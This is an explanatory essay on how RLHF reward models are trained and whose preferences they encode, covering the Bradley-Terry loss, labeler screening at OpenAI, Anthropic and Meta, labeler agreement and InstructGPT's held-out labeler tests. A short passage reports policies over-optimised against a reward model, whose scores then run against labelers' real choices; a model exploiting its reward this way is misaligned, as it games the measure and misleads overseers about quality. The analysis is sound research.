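# Whose preferences reward models encode: how labelers are chosen, how well models predict people outside the training group, and the limits of aligning to a small group

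## How a reward model learns from people's comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. Before that, in pretraining, a developer trains the model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a very large body of writing. A model that predicts web pages well may still answer questions poorly, and nobody has a formula that a computer could use to calculate how good an answer is. In RLHF, people instead compare responses, a neural network learns to predict which ones they choose, and the language model then trains to produce responses that the network scores highly.

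The reward model is the network that predicts the choices. It gives each response to a prompt a single number, which is higher for responses that the people who made the comparisons would probably prefer. These people are labelers, a term for anyone a developer pays or recruits to judge AI outputs for training. The labeler pool is all the labelers whose judgments go into one training set. The policy is the language model trained using the reward model's scores. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that selects an action in each situation. Here the situation is a prompt and the action is a response.

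Researchers first developed the method for simulated robots and Atari games. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to almost anything a customer might type and named the resulting models InstructGPT. The InstructGPT team hired about 40 contractors as labelers.

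### From a prompt to a comparison

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), uses an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback on the responses of many language models. Someone asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and that it is good to check the latest sources. The person preferred GPT-4's response.

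That choice is a comparison, and a training set stores it as the prompt $x$, the preferred response $y_w$ (w for winner) and the rejected response $y_l$ (l for loser), without the reason for the choice. This person may have wanted the right name, liked the note of caution, or assumed the longer response was more careful. A reward model has to learn from thousands of comparisons which features preferred responses tend to have, and it can give those features the wrong weights. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers make small improvements to summaries. When the edit made the summary shorter, people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time because it had learned a bias towards longer summaries.

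OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three stages, and the comparisons came in the second. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, labelers wrote responses to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained its pretrained model GPT-3 to imitate them. Labelers then ranked between four and nine of the models' responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yields many comparisons, since four responses contain six pairs and nine contain 36. In the last stage, the policy trained on about 31,000 further prompts, using only the reward model's scores to judge its responses. The pipeline relies on comparisons because, as Liu and colleagues point out, people often find it much easier to choose between two responses than to write an ideal one.

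### The Bradley-Terry formula and the training loss

To build the reward model, the developer takes the fine-tuned language model, removes the last layer, which produces the probabilities of the next word, and puts in its place a layer with one number as its output. At the start these numbers mean nothing. Training gives them a meaning through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula of 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

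$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and the left-hand side is the probability that a labeler prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$. Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the Ramaphosa response 1.5 and the Zuma response 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a labeler prefers the Ramaphosa response is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction because only the difference matters, so a reward has meaning only in comparison with another.

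The training loss measures how badly the predictions fit the recorded choices:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

$D$ is the set of comparisons, $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the network, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over $D$. For a single comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the labeler's choice.

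| Reward gap | Predicted chance that the labeler picks the higher-scored response | Loss if the labeler picks it | Loss if the labeler picks the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Training changes $\theta$ in small steps that lower the average. Each comparison pushes the winner's score up relative to the loser's, with a strength equal to one minus the predicted probability of the recorded choice, so the least expected choices change the network most. At a gap of 1 in Ramaphosa's favour, a choice of Ramaphosa widens the gap with a strength of 0.27, while a choice of Zuma narrows it with a strength of 0.73. Because one network scores every response, a step taken for this prompt also shifts the scores of other responses that give a name, add a caveat or run long. This is how the reward model learns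 to score responses that no labeler has seen.

### From the reward model to the policy

In the last stage, the policy starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model. It generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring responses slightly more probable. Over many rounds, a policy trained with the example's reward model would move away from a bare "Jacob Zuma" and towards the fuller, hedged response.

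The score that PPO maximises includes a penalty:

$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

$\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the response, $\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the fine-tuned model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the fine-tuned model. Stiennon and colleagues showed why the penalty matters by training policies against one reward model with penalties of different strengths, then asking labelers to compare the results with summaries written by people. Light optimisation improved the summaries. As optimisation increased, labelers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' choices. The score is an estimate of what labelers would choose, and it is reliable only for responses similar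 to those they have judged.

Training of this kind also sharpens preferences. At the optimum of the penalised score, the odds between two responses are the fine-tuned model's odds multiplied by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$. With a reward gap of 1 and $\beta = 1$, the odds rise by a factor of 2.7. Stiennon and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05 for their main runs, which makes the factor $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. PPO only approximates the optimum, but it pushes the odds in the same direction, so a response that 73% of labelers would choose can become almost the only one the policy gives.

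Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons. DPO replaces the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula with the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability of giving a response and the starting model's. Liu and colleagues note that DPO keeps the formula's assumptions, so doubts about whose comparisons were used apply equally to DPO.

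### All labelers as one person

Each entry in $D$ has a prompt, a winner and a loser. The loss has no term for the person who made the choice. Suppose that 100 labelers judge the two responses about the president, and 73 of them choose Ramaphosa. The loss on this pair is lowest at a gap of $\log(73/27)$, which is about 1. If a single labeler instead judges the pair 100 times and chooses Ramaphosa 73 times, the loss and the gap are the same, so neither can be used to tell a settled disagreement between labelers from one labeler's indecision.

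Liu and colleagues formally state the standard model's assumption that all labelers share one preference mechanism. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the feedback but is missing from the training data, and the labeler's identity fits that definition.

Researchers have tried adding the labeler to the model. A common version multiplies the reward gap by a number for each labeler, which is large for people whose choices follow the reward closely and small for people whose choices look random. This version still fits one reward for everyone, so a labeler with unusual values may look careless. Richer versions fit separate rewards to individuals or groups.

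The training data often could not show whether labelers disagreed about a comparison, because only one person had judged it. Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons judged by only one contractor each to save money, and Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison to cover more comparisons.

### Pair accuracy and inter-labeler agreement

Developers check a reward model by its pair accuracy, which is the share of comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the response that the person chose. If the labeler chose Ramaphosa and the model scores that response 1.5 and the other 0.5, the pair counts as correct. It would also count if the chosen response scored only 0.01 higher. Random guessing would score 50%. The natural benchmark is inter-labeler agreement, which is how often two labelers who judge the same pair choose the same response. Ouyang and colleagues report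 72.6% agreement among the labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data, and Stiennon and colleagues report 72% among theirs.

Neither figure should reach 100%, because people disagree. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Mansoor, 2023) highlights two pairs of summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' data. Labelers were unanimous on one pair and split 11 to 11 on the other. Whichever summary a reward model scores higher in the second pair, it will be wrong for half of the labelers.

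A reward model's pair accuracy can correctly exceed the rate at which labelers agree with each other. Suppose 73% of a pool prefers the response naming Ramaphosa as president and 27% prefers the one naming Zuma. A reward model can give the higher score to only one response, so it can match at most 73% of the choices. Two labelers picked at random will both choose Ramaphosa 53.3% of the time and both choose Zuma 7.3% of the time, so they will agree only 60.6% of the time. InstructGPT's labelers agreed 72.6% of the time, which implies a maximum pair accuracy between about 73% and 84%. The low end applies if the pool is unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the rest, and the high end if it splits 84 to 16 on every pair. InstructGPT's reward models scored about 72% on labelers from their own training pool, which may be close to the maximum or well below it.

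It is harder to say how much of the disagreement is a matter of taste. The researchers in the summary project, who had designed the task, agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and about 80% on the easiest. After discussing a comparison, they agreed about 95% of the time. Some of the disagreement must therefore have come from oversights or different readings of the criteria, though discussion can also lead one side to give way. Taking the majority choice of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, which also suggests that some of the disagreement was noise. But a summary can be checked against its source text, while answers to prompts about politics or morals often have nothing comparable, so real differences between people probably account for more of the disagreement there.

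A high agreement rate is also ambiguous, because it can come from easy pairs, clear instructions or a pool of like-minded people. On news summaries, a reward model from Stiennon and colleagues matched labelers' choices 66.5% of the time, while the labelers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. The model predicted a labeler's choices about as well as another labeler in the pool would have, but the 66.5% figure doesn't measure how well it predicts the choices of anyone outside the pool.

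### Other influences on the score

Labelers' own tastes are only part of what a reward model absorbs. Ouyang and colleagues list several of the other influences themselves, and later work adds to them:

- the written instructions that labelers follow;
- the researchers who answer labelers' questions about difficult cases;
- the users whose prompts the developer samples;
- the responses that the developer offers for comparison;
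- the pretrained model underneath, since Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that reward models with identical comparison data still differed in the values they favoured, according to the language model from which each had started.

When developers talk about training on "human preferences," they mean training on a score from a reward model. That score may be based on the choices of a few dozen people, who followed someone else's instructions and compared responses to prompts from a particular set of customers. The reward model merges their choices as if one person had made them, which raises the question of whose preferences the score represents.

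## How developers screened and chose their labelers

Developers hire labelers to judge their models' responses. They choose where to recruit, test the applicants, write the instructions, and keep some labelers on longer than others. Each step can affect which responses a reward model later scores highly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta described their methods in papers published between 2020 and 2023. They differed most on whether labelers should have to agree with the company's own researchers.

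### Agreement with researchers in the summarization project

For OpenAI's 2020 summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues first compared many summaries themselves. They hired a few labelers to do the same, discussed the disagreements, and then wrote instructions for a larger group, hired through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. New labelers went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some comparisons, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the labelers who met minimums for speed and agreement with the researchers' choices.

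The researchers kept checking labelers' work after training them. Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's comparisons came from a shared pool, so the researchers could see who disagreed with whom. They also labeled some comparisons themselves, showed labelers examples of disagreement, held office hours and occasional video calls, and fired the lowest performers. On summaries from one of the smaller models, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so labelers agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other.

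The team then filtered the data more strictly, but excluding labelers with lower agreement rates did not improve the reward model, and excluding low-confidence labels made it less accurate. These labelers had already passed the training, so the experiment did not test what happens without screening. It does suggest that once labelers are reasonably competent, a developer may lose more by discarding labels than it gains from higher agreement.

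### InstructGPT's screening test

Unlike the summarization project, InstructGPT included some prompts on controversial topics. Ouyang and colleagues therefore wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful responses. They took candidates from Upwork and Scale AI and assessed them in four ways:

1. Candidates flagged sensitive speech in a set of prompts and responses that the researchers had already labeled. "Sensitive" covered anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, including toxic, sexual, violent, judgmental and political text. The researchers measured how often a candidate's flags matched their own.
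2. Candidates ranked several responses to customers' prompts by overall quality, and the researchers measured agreement with their own rankings.
3. Candidates wrote responses to a few sensitive prompts that required nuance. The researchers rated each response from 1 to 7 and calculated an average.
4. Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

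The fourth item was a workaround for OpenAI's inability, for legal reasons, to hire contractors on demographic criteria. OpenAI used it to try to build a team that could collectively recognise sensitive speech about many groups. The item measured candidates' confidence in recognising such speech, but members of a group might still have disagreed with a candidate's judgments.

The researchers set soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on both flagging and ranking, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written responses. They then used their judgment to choose from the anonymised results, and hired about 40 people.

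Three of the four criteria scored candidates on their agreement with OpenAI's researchers or on a grade the researchers gave them. A candidate who thought the researchers flagged too much political speech would have lost points even if they read carefully. The mix of prompts would have limited the effect on the reward model, because labelers marked only 6.9% of the prompts in its training data as sensitive, 7.7% as requests for opinionated content and 1.1% as requests for a moral judgment. The ranking test could have had a broader effect, because it covered overall quality and so favored candidates who shared the researchers' taste in ordinary answers too.

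### What OpenAI told its labelers to value

OpenAI told InstructGPT's labelers to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks when evaluating the finished models. Ouyang and colleagues explain that the evaluation priorities reflected what they really cared about. Using those priorities in training would have meant deciding when a model should refuse a request, which they left to later work.

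Suppose a user asks for the fastest way to lose 10 kilos before a wedding. One response gives a strict fasting plan, and another explains why a slower diet is safer. A labeler following the training instructions might choose the fasting plan because it answers the question, but choose the slower diet in the final evaluation. The reward model learned only from choices made under the training instructions.

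The evaluation instructions also covered trade-offs. Labelers could rate a much more helpful response above one that was slightly more truthful or harmless, except in high-stakes areas such as medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, they were to consider which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant. They were also to remember international users, for whom "football" might not mean American football and "the president" might not mean the US president. A developer can use a rule like this to include the perspective of people outside the labeler pool, but only if someone thinks to write the rule.

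The InstructGPT researchers revised the instructions throughout the project and answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room, where one answer could settle similar cases for everyone who read it. Some of the agreement among the labelers probably came from this shared guidance.

### Who the labelers were

Both OpenAI teams sent their labelers a voluntary, anonymous survey. The InstructGPT survey had 19 respondents, less than half of the labelers, and the summarization survey had 21.

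| | Summarization (2020) | InstructGPT (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 21 | 19 |
| Most common nationalities | 45% American, 30% Filipino | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American |
| Age | 43% in their twenties, none 60 or over | about 75% under 35, none 65 or over |
| Women | 62% | 44% |
| University degree | 85% | 89% |

The nationality figures for InstructGPT's labelers are consistent with 18 responses: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries. One Zimbabwean is therefore reported as 5% of the sample. The pool was international but young and highly educated, and adding or removing a few people would have changed its make-up considerably.

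The survey also counts each labeler once, while the reward model's training loss weights labelers by how many comparisons they made. A labeler who judged 10,000 pairs would have had ten times as much weight as one who judged 1,000.

### Anthropic's lighter selection

Anthropic first recruited labelers from among US-based workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay, and invited only those with the site's "master" qualification (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). At each turn of a conversation with a model, the workers chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. In a separate task, they tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the more harmful of the two.

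Anthropic's researchers spot-checked workers' writing because they guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also be better judges of its responses. They did not require workers to agree with their own choices. They concentrated on the roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data and chose which workers to keep from that group. Anthropic later added people from Upwork after a similarly light check.

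Workers mostly used their own ideas of what was helpful or harmful, although the researchers told them that "lying isn't helpful". The researchers did not expect much fact-checking and noticed that workers often preferred responses with broken web links.

Bai and colleagues later found that workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time, which they called poor compared with OpenAI's two projects. The tasks differed, so harder comparisons may explain some of the gap. Bai and colleagues had hoped that a large and varied dataset would make up for the lack of filtering, and their results give this some support. Reward models trained on the workers' choices did much better than plain language models on test comparisons that Anthropic had built to measure helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

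If 25 workers each match the researchers' choice 63% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority will match it about 91% of the time. A reward model can average out errors in a similar way when it learns from many similar comparisons. But this only works if workers make different mistakes. If most of them are impressed by links they don't click, adding workers won't help, and the reward model will learn to give answers with links higher scores.

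Choosing MTurk also affected who the labelers were. *Whose Preferences?* (2024), a study of people's judgments about fairness, recruited participants from both MTurk and Prolific, another site for paid online studies. The Prolific group was less conservative, less educated and more diverse in sexual orientation than the MTurk group, and the sample as a whole did not match the US population. Anthropic tried MTurk workers from other countries and found the quality considerably lower, but it relied on spot checks rather than a systematic study, so the finding is weak evidence for excluding those workers.

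### Meta's four tests

Meta set more formal tests for the people who labeled data for Llama 2, the family of language models it released in 2023. Candidates had to pass four stages:

- a 50-minute test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, with a pass mark of 90% on the first part and an average score of 4 on the other two;
- 42 questions about sensitive topics, the ranking of answers and the writing of answers, with 80% agreement with Meta's criteria and a score of 4 out of 5 on the written examples;
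- 31 questions in which candidates graded and ranked answers, with a pass for those who matched the Meta team's preferences on more than 26;
- a writing test in which candidates answered at least 6 of 18 prompts and needed an average score above 4.

The first stage mostly measured language skills. The second and third required labelers to agree with Meta, and the third set a higher bar than InstructGPT's test, at 27 out of 31 (87%).

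When a prompt could lead to a problematic response, Meta told the people writing example answers to put harmlessness before helpfulness, whereas OpenAI told labelers to put helpfulness first when training InstructGPT. Meta also trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. A response explaining how the organisers of a Ponzi scheme set it up scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. With a single reward model, labelers would each have had to decide for themselves how to weigh helpfulness against safety.

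### How a cutoff changes the pool

A screening test can greatly change the makeup of a labeler pool. Suppose that half the candidates agree with the researchers on 80% of items and the other half agree on 65%, and that passing requires matching the researchers on 30 of 40 items (75%). Luck affects scores on a test this short, but about 84% of the first group will pass and only about 12% of the second. The first group, which was half of the candidates, will then make up about 87% of the labelers.

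| Test | Passes among the 80% group | Passes among the 65% group | Resulting pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 items, 30 needed | 84% | 12% | 87 to 13 |
| 160 items, 120 needed | 95% | under 1% | over 99 to under 1 |
| 31 items, 27 needed | 23% | 0.6% | 98 to 2 |

The second row keeps the cutoff at 75% but makes the test four times as long, so luck affects the result less. The last row uses the length and pass mark of Meta's third test. Most of the first group now fail too, but almost nobody from the second group passes.

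These figures don't depend on why the second group agrees less often. Its members may be careless and make mistakes everywhere. Or they may read as carefully as the first group but disagree with the researchers mostly about political humour. Suppose the test has 30 ordinary items and 10 about political humour, and the first group matches the researchers on 80% of each kind. If the second group matches them on 80% of the ordinary items but only 20% of the political ones, its overall agreement is again 65%.

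On the 40-item test, about 8% of these careful dissenters would pass, compared with 12% of careless candidates, because the dissenters' scores vary less from one test to another. In the resulting pool, people who agree with the researchers would outnumber dissenters by about 91 to 9. The candidates as a whole were evenly split on political humour, but the pool would take the researchers' side about 75% of the time, so most of the disagreement would be gone before labeling begins. In a reward model trained on such pairs, the best-fitting gap between the two responses' scores would rise from 0 to about 1.1, and training the policy would then strengthen the preference further.

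### Carelessness, skill and honest disagreement

Developers have good reason to screen labelers, since some labels do not reflect any plausible preference. In PRISM, a dataset of feedback on many language models, one participant gave a response that only repeated the prompt 47 out of 100 one time and 1 another time. Labelers also need to understand the task, and some judgments require knowledge that most people lack. For example, someone who can't read code is unlikely to be able to tell a working program from a broken one. Tests with clear right answers, such as reading comprehension tests, can catch some of these problems without screening candidates for agreement with the developer's opinions.

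Agreement with researchers is a cruder measure because it also depends on how the developer phrases the question. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed with each other 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, and they also agreed more with the researchers. An overall preference requires each worker to decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

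InstructGPT's ranking test asked candidates to rank responses by overall quality. A candidate could have seen the same strengths and weaknesses as the researchers but weighed them differently, and so fallen below 75% agreement. Asking about each quality separately would let a developer check whether candidates can recognise an unsafe response without also checking whether they share the developer's attitude to risk. The developer would then have to decide how much each quality counts, which would at least make that choice visible.

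### Removing inconsistent labelers

Developers can also check whether each labeler gives consistent answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should do this before deciding how to combine different people's preferences. They draw on research on opinion surveys. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave largely unrelated answers. Many seemed to have no settled opinion and answered only because they were asked.

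Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers non-attitudes and distinguish them from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. A constructed preference still carries some information about a person's values, though it may change with the wording of the question.

The researchers looked for non-attitudes and constructed preferences in two datasets. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which a participant scored the same response to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One participant scored a standard greeting at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later. The classifications rest on the researchers'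 interpretation, and the 44 cases include only people who had already contradicted themselves, so the proportions do not describe labelers in general.

The second dataset was *PluriHarms*, which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) built to record both agreement and disagreement about harm. Its US-based participants rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording. About 71% of participants' ratings differed by no more than 15 points between the two versions, while 16.7% differed by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a very similar request in different technical language.

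The paper also gives a higher inconsistency rate, 36%, for PluriHarms. That rate includes four more pairs in which the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful, so some of the differences it counts may be reasonable. The three equivalent pairs provide clearer evidence, but they are a small basis for general conclusions.

To see how inconsistency affects group verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues needed a measure that covered more than a few repeated prompts. They used three language models to sort the prompts into 36 harm themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and kept the assignments on which all three agreed. For each participant $a$ and theme $t$, they then calculated

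$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{Var}_{a,t}}{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}^{\text{rand}}_{a}(t)\big]}$$

The ratio divides the variance of a participant's ratings within the theme by the average variance of equally large random sets of the same person's ratings. A ratio well below 1 means that the person's ratings vary less within the theme than across prompts picked at random. A ratio near 1 means that the theme makes little difference to how much their ratings vary.

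The more consistent half of participants rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. Across participants, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Removing highly inconsistent participants flipped the majority harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts, potentially from acceptable to harmful.

In a simulation of small labeling teams, described in an appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five participants for each prompt and took a majority vote, counting the prompt as harmful above a threshold of 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half of participants changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The paper does not show how the 18.6% follows from these counts. The simulation also splits participants at the median, so it excludes half of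 them, far more than removing a few bad labelers would.

The inconsistency ratio can also penalise participants for recognising that some prompts are more harmful than others. For example, a theme about animal cruelty might contain a question about mousetraps and a request for torture methods. A participant who rates them 10 and 95 has drawn an obvious distinction, yet adds more variance than someone who rates both at 90. Dividing by the person's usual variance corrects for how widely they use the scale, but not for real differences between prompts within a theme. The measure may therefore favour people who consider whole topics harmful, which would also help explain why the "consistent" participants gave higher ratings.

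Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone does not explain the inconsistencies, because they remain among people who pass attention checks and vary with wording and content. They also accept that nobody yet knows whether filtering by their measure would improve a reward model. The summarization project's experience with dropping labelers is a reason for caution, although it used a different filter on a different task. PluriHarms also differs from ordinary reward-model training because its participants rated prompts, while labelers usually compare responses.

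Even so, the finding is a problem for anyone who hopes to screen for quality without affecting values. This filter did not compare participants with a developer's researchers, but it still made the average judgment stricter. If a developer trained a model only on the stricter half's ratings, the model would probably treat more requests as harmful. Whether that is an improvement depends on why the other half gave lower ratings, and the variance of their ratings is not enough to determine the reason.

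Developers could get better evidence of each labeler's consistency by repeating some items. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest making 5–8% of each labeler's items repeats, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, preferably in different sessions. They estimate that a 5% repeat rate would add $250 to a $5,000 labeling budget. Developers could not infer consistency from a labeler's background instead, because demographic, political and psychological traits explained little of the variation in the inconsistency ratio.

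Repeats also have a limit, because a labeler who always takes "helpful" to mean "emotionally supportive" will pass even if the developer meant "informative". But the test would catch a careless candidate from the invented example above and pass the careful dissenter, whereas a test of agreement with researchers could not do both.

### Recent disclosure and the case for experts

Researchers could test these alternatives on PluriHarms because it includes participants' traits alongside their ratings. Anyone with the data can drop a group of people and see which verdicts change. OpenAI's surveys did not allow this because they were anonymous and did not link respondents to their choices as labelers. The surveys show that 22% of respondents were Filipino, but not whether Filipino labelers preferred different responses.

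Researchers can also draw different conclusions from the same ratings. Li and colleagues found that both the prompt and the participant's perspective shaped judgments of harm, and they favour systems that adapt to different viewpoints. Ghafouri and colleagues treat some of that variation as a sign that people had no stable view. Each explanation may hold for different participants, so a developer needs repeated judgments from the same people to tell which one applies.

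*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support people's control over their own decisions, used language models as judges and compared them with 468 Prolific workers. The workers rated 900 responses about five times each. An individual worker's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI's model o3 reached 0.58 with the workers' average. When the researchers reviewed cases where o3 and the workers disagreed, they tended to agree with o3. They suggest that the workers may have lacked domain knowledge or spent too little time on the task.

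If that explanation is right, it supports hiring people with relevant expertise and giving them more time. A doctor is more likely to notice a dangerous dose, and a programmer a bug, but their training helps them less in deciding how bluntly to discuss a terminal illness or whether a joke about a politician is acceptable. The comparison with o3 has the same weakness as the earlier screening tests, because the researchers' own judgment decided who was right. A developer that replaces its labelers with an AI judge still has to choose people whose judgments it can test the AI against.

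## InstructGPT's tests on labelers outside the training set

InstructGPT's labelers had passed a screening test and worked closely with OpenAI's researchers, so the reward model might have learned preferences specific to those 40 or so people. Ouyang and colleagues ran two experiments to check. Both used held-out labelers, people whose judgments were not used in training, so the experiments are easy to confuse. In the preference test, newly hired labelers compared responses from the finished language models. In the cross-validation test, OpenAI left some original labelers' judgments out of the training data and measured how well reward models predicted them.

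### New labelers compare the finished models

For the preference test, OpenAI hired a separate group of labelers through the same vendors, Upwork and Scale AI, but did not give them the screening test. The new labelers and the training labelers compared several models with one baseline, a 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had fine-tuned only on examples written by labelers. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which labelers preferred its response to the baseline's. The prompts came from customers whose prompts OpenAI had not used in training.

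The held-out labelers and the training labelers gave similar results. In both groups, every InstructGPT model had a much higher win rate than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the models "aren't simply overfitting to the preferences of our training labelers". Overfitting means learning details of the training data that don't hold elsewhere.

GPT-3 was easy to beat, however, because it often didn't do what a prompt asked. In one example the researchers picked to illustrate the difference, the prompt asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, while InstructGPT began the story. People with very different values would probably agree that the story is the better response. On tasks where the response should use only information from the prompt, such as summarization, InstructGPT made things up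 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Labelers even preferred the smallest InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size.

In direct comparisons, the training labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, with a margin of error of 3 points. A preference this strong can hide differences between groups. Suppose GPT-3 fails at the task on 70% of prompts, where everyone prefers InstructGPT, and both models succeed on the other 30%, where the training labelers split evenly. That gives 85% overall. A new group that preferred GPT-3's response on 60% of the prompts where both succeed would still choose InstructGPT 82% of the time, which is within the margin of error.

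Only 11.2% of the test prompts asked for opinionated content, and only 0.8% asked for a moral judgment. The preference test is therefore good evidence that unscreened workers also liked InstructGPT's large improvements over GPT-3, such as following instructions better, but weak evidence of how they would choose between two competent answers to a question on which people disagree.

### Reward models and the labelers left out of training

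For the cross-validation test, OpenAI split its labelers into five groups with roughly equal amounts of comparison data. The researchers trained a reward model on four groups and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been held out once. They ran the whole procedure with three random seeds, which set the chance elements of training, producing 15 reward models. If all 40 labelers contributed, each model was trained on data from about 32 people and tested on data from about eight others.

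The reward models predicted the choices of labelers in their training groups with 72.4 ± 0.4% accuracy, and those of the left-out labelers with 69.6 ± 0.9%. An appendix swaps the two figures, apparently by mistake, since the main text describes accuracy as slightly lower for the left-out labelers.

The drop is 2.8 points, with a margin of about 1 point if the errors in the two figures are independent. The reward models' advantage over random guessing was therefore about an eighth smaller for new people. The amount of training data can't explain the drop, because the same models produced both figures. Part of it might be because the left-out group judged some harder pairs. Most comparisons had only one labeler, so the pairs that group judged were mostly different from those the other four groups judged, and some may have been harder to predict.

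The small drop in accuracy suggests that most of what the reward models learned from one set of labelers also applied to their colleagues. Overfitting to individuals would have produced a larger drop. If one labeler supplied much of the training data and always ranked responses with bulleted lists first, for example, the reward model would learn to score lists too highly and would be less accurate for labelers who don't share that taste.

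However, the left-out labelers were colleagues of the labelers in the training group. They had passed the same screening test, read the same instructions and had access to the same chat room.

| | Preference test | Cross-validation test |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out labelers | New people from the same vendors | One-fifth of the original labelers at a time |
| Screened by OpenAI | No | Yes |
| What OpenAI tested | Finished language models | Reward models |
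| Measure | How often labelers preferred each model | Pair accuracy |
| Result | About the same as for training labelers | 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for training labelers |

Neither test measured how accurately a reward model predicts the choices of unscreened people. The unscreened labelers judged only the finished language models, and the reward models in the cross-validation test predicted only screened labelers' choices. OpenAI's post about InstructGPT introduces both experiments right after warning that the influences on its data don't guarantee that the models match any broader group's preferences.

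### Why the unscreened labelers agreed more

The training labelers agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, compared with 77.3 ± 1.3% for the unscreened held-out labelers. These 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The higher agreement among the held-out labelers is surprising because OpenAI had selected its training labelers partly for agreement with its researchers, and people who agree with the same researchers should also tend to agree with one another.

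The training and held-out labelers may have judged different kinds of response pairs. The held-out labelers produced no training data, so their judgments came from evaluations, which included GPT-3's often poor responses. Most of the training comparisons were between responses from OpenAI's supervised models, which were probably closer in quality. If 85% of labelers' choices favour InstructGPT over GPT-3, two labelers who judge the same pair independently will agree at least 74.5% of the time ($0.85^2 + 0.15^2$). That is higher than the training labelers' agreement rate, even assuming no difference between the two groups of labelers.

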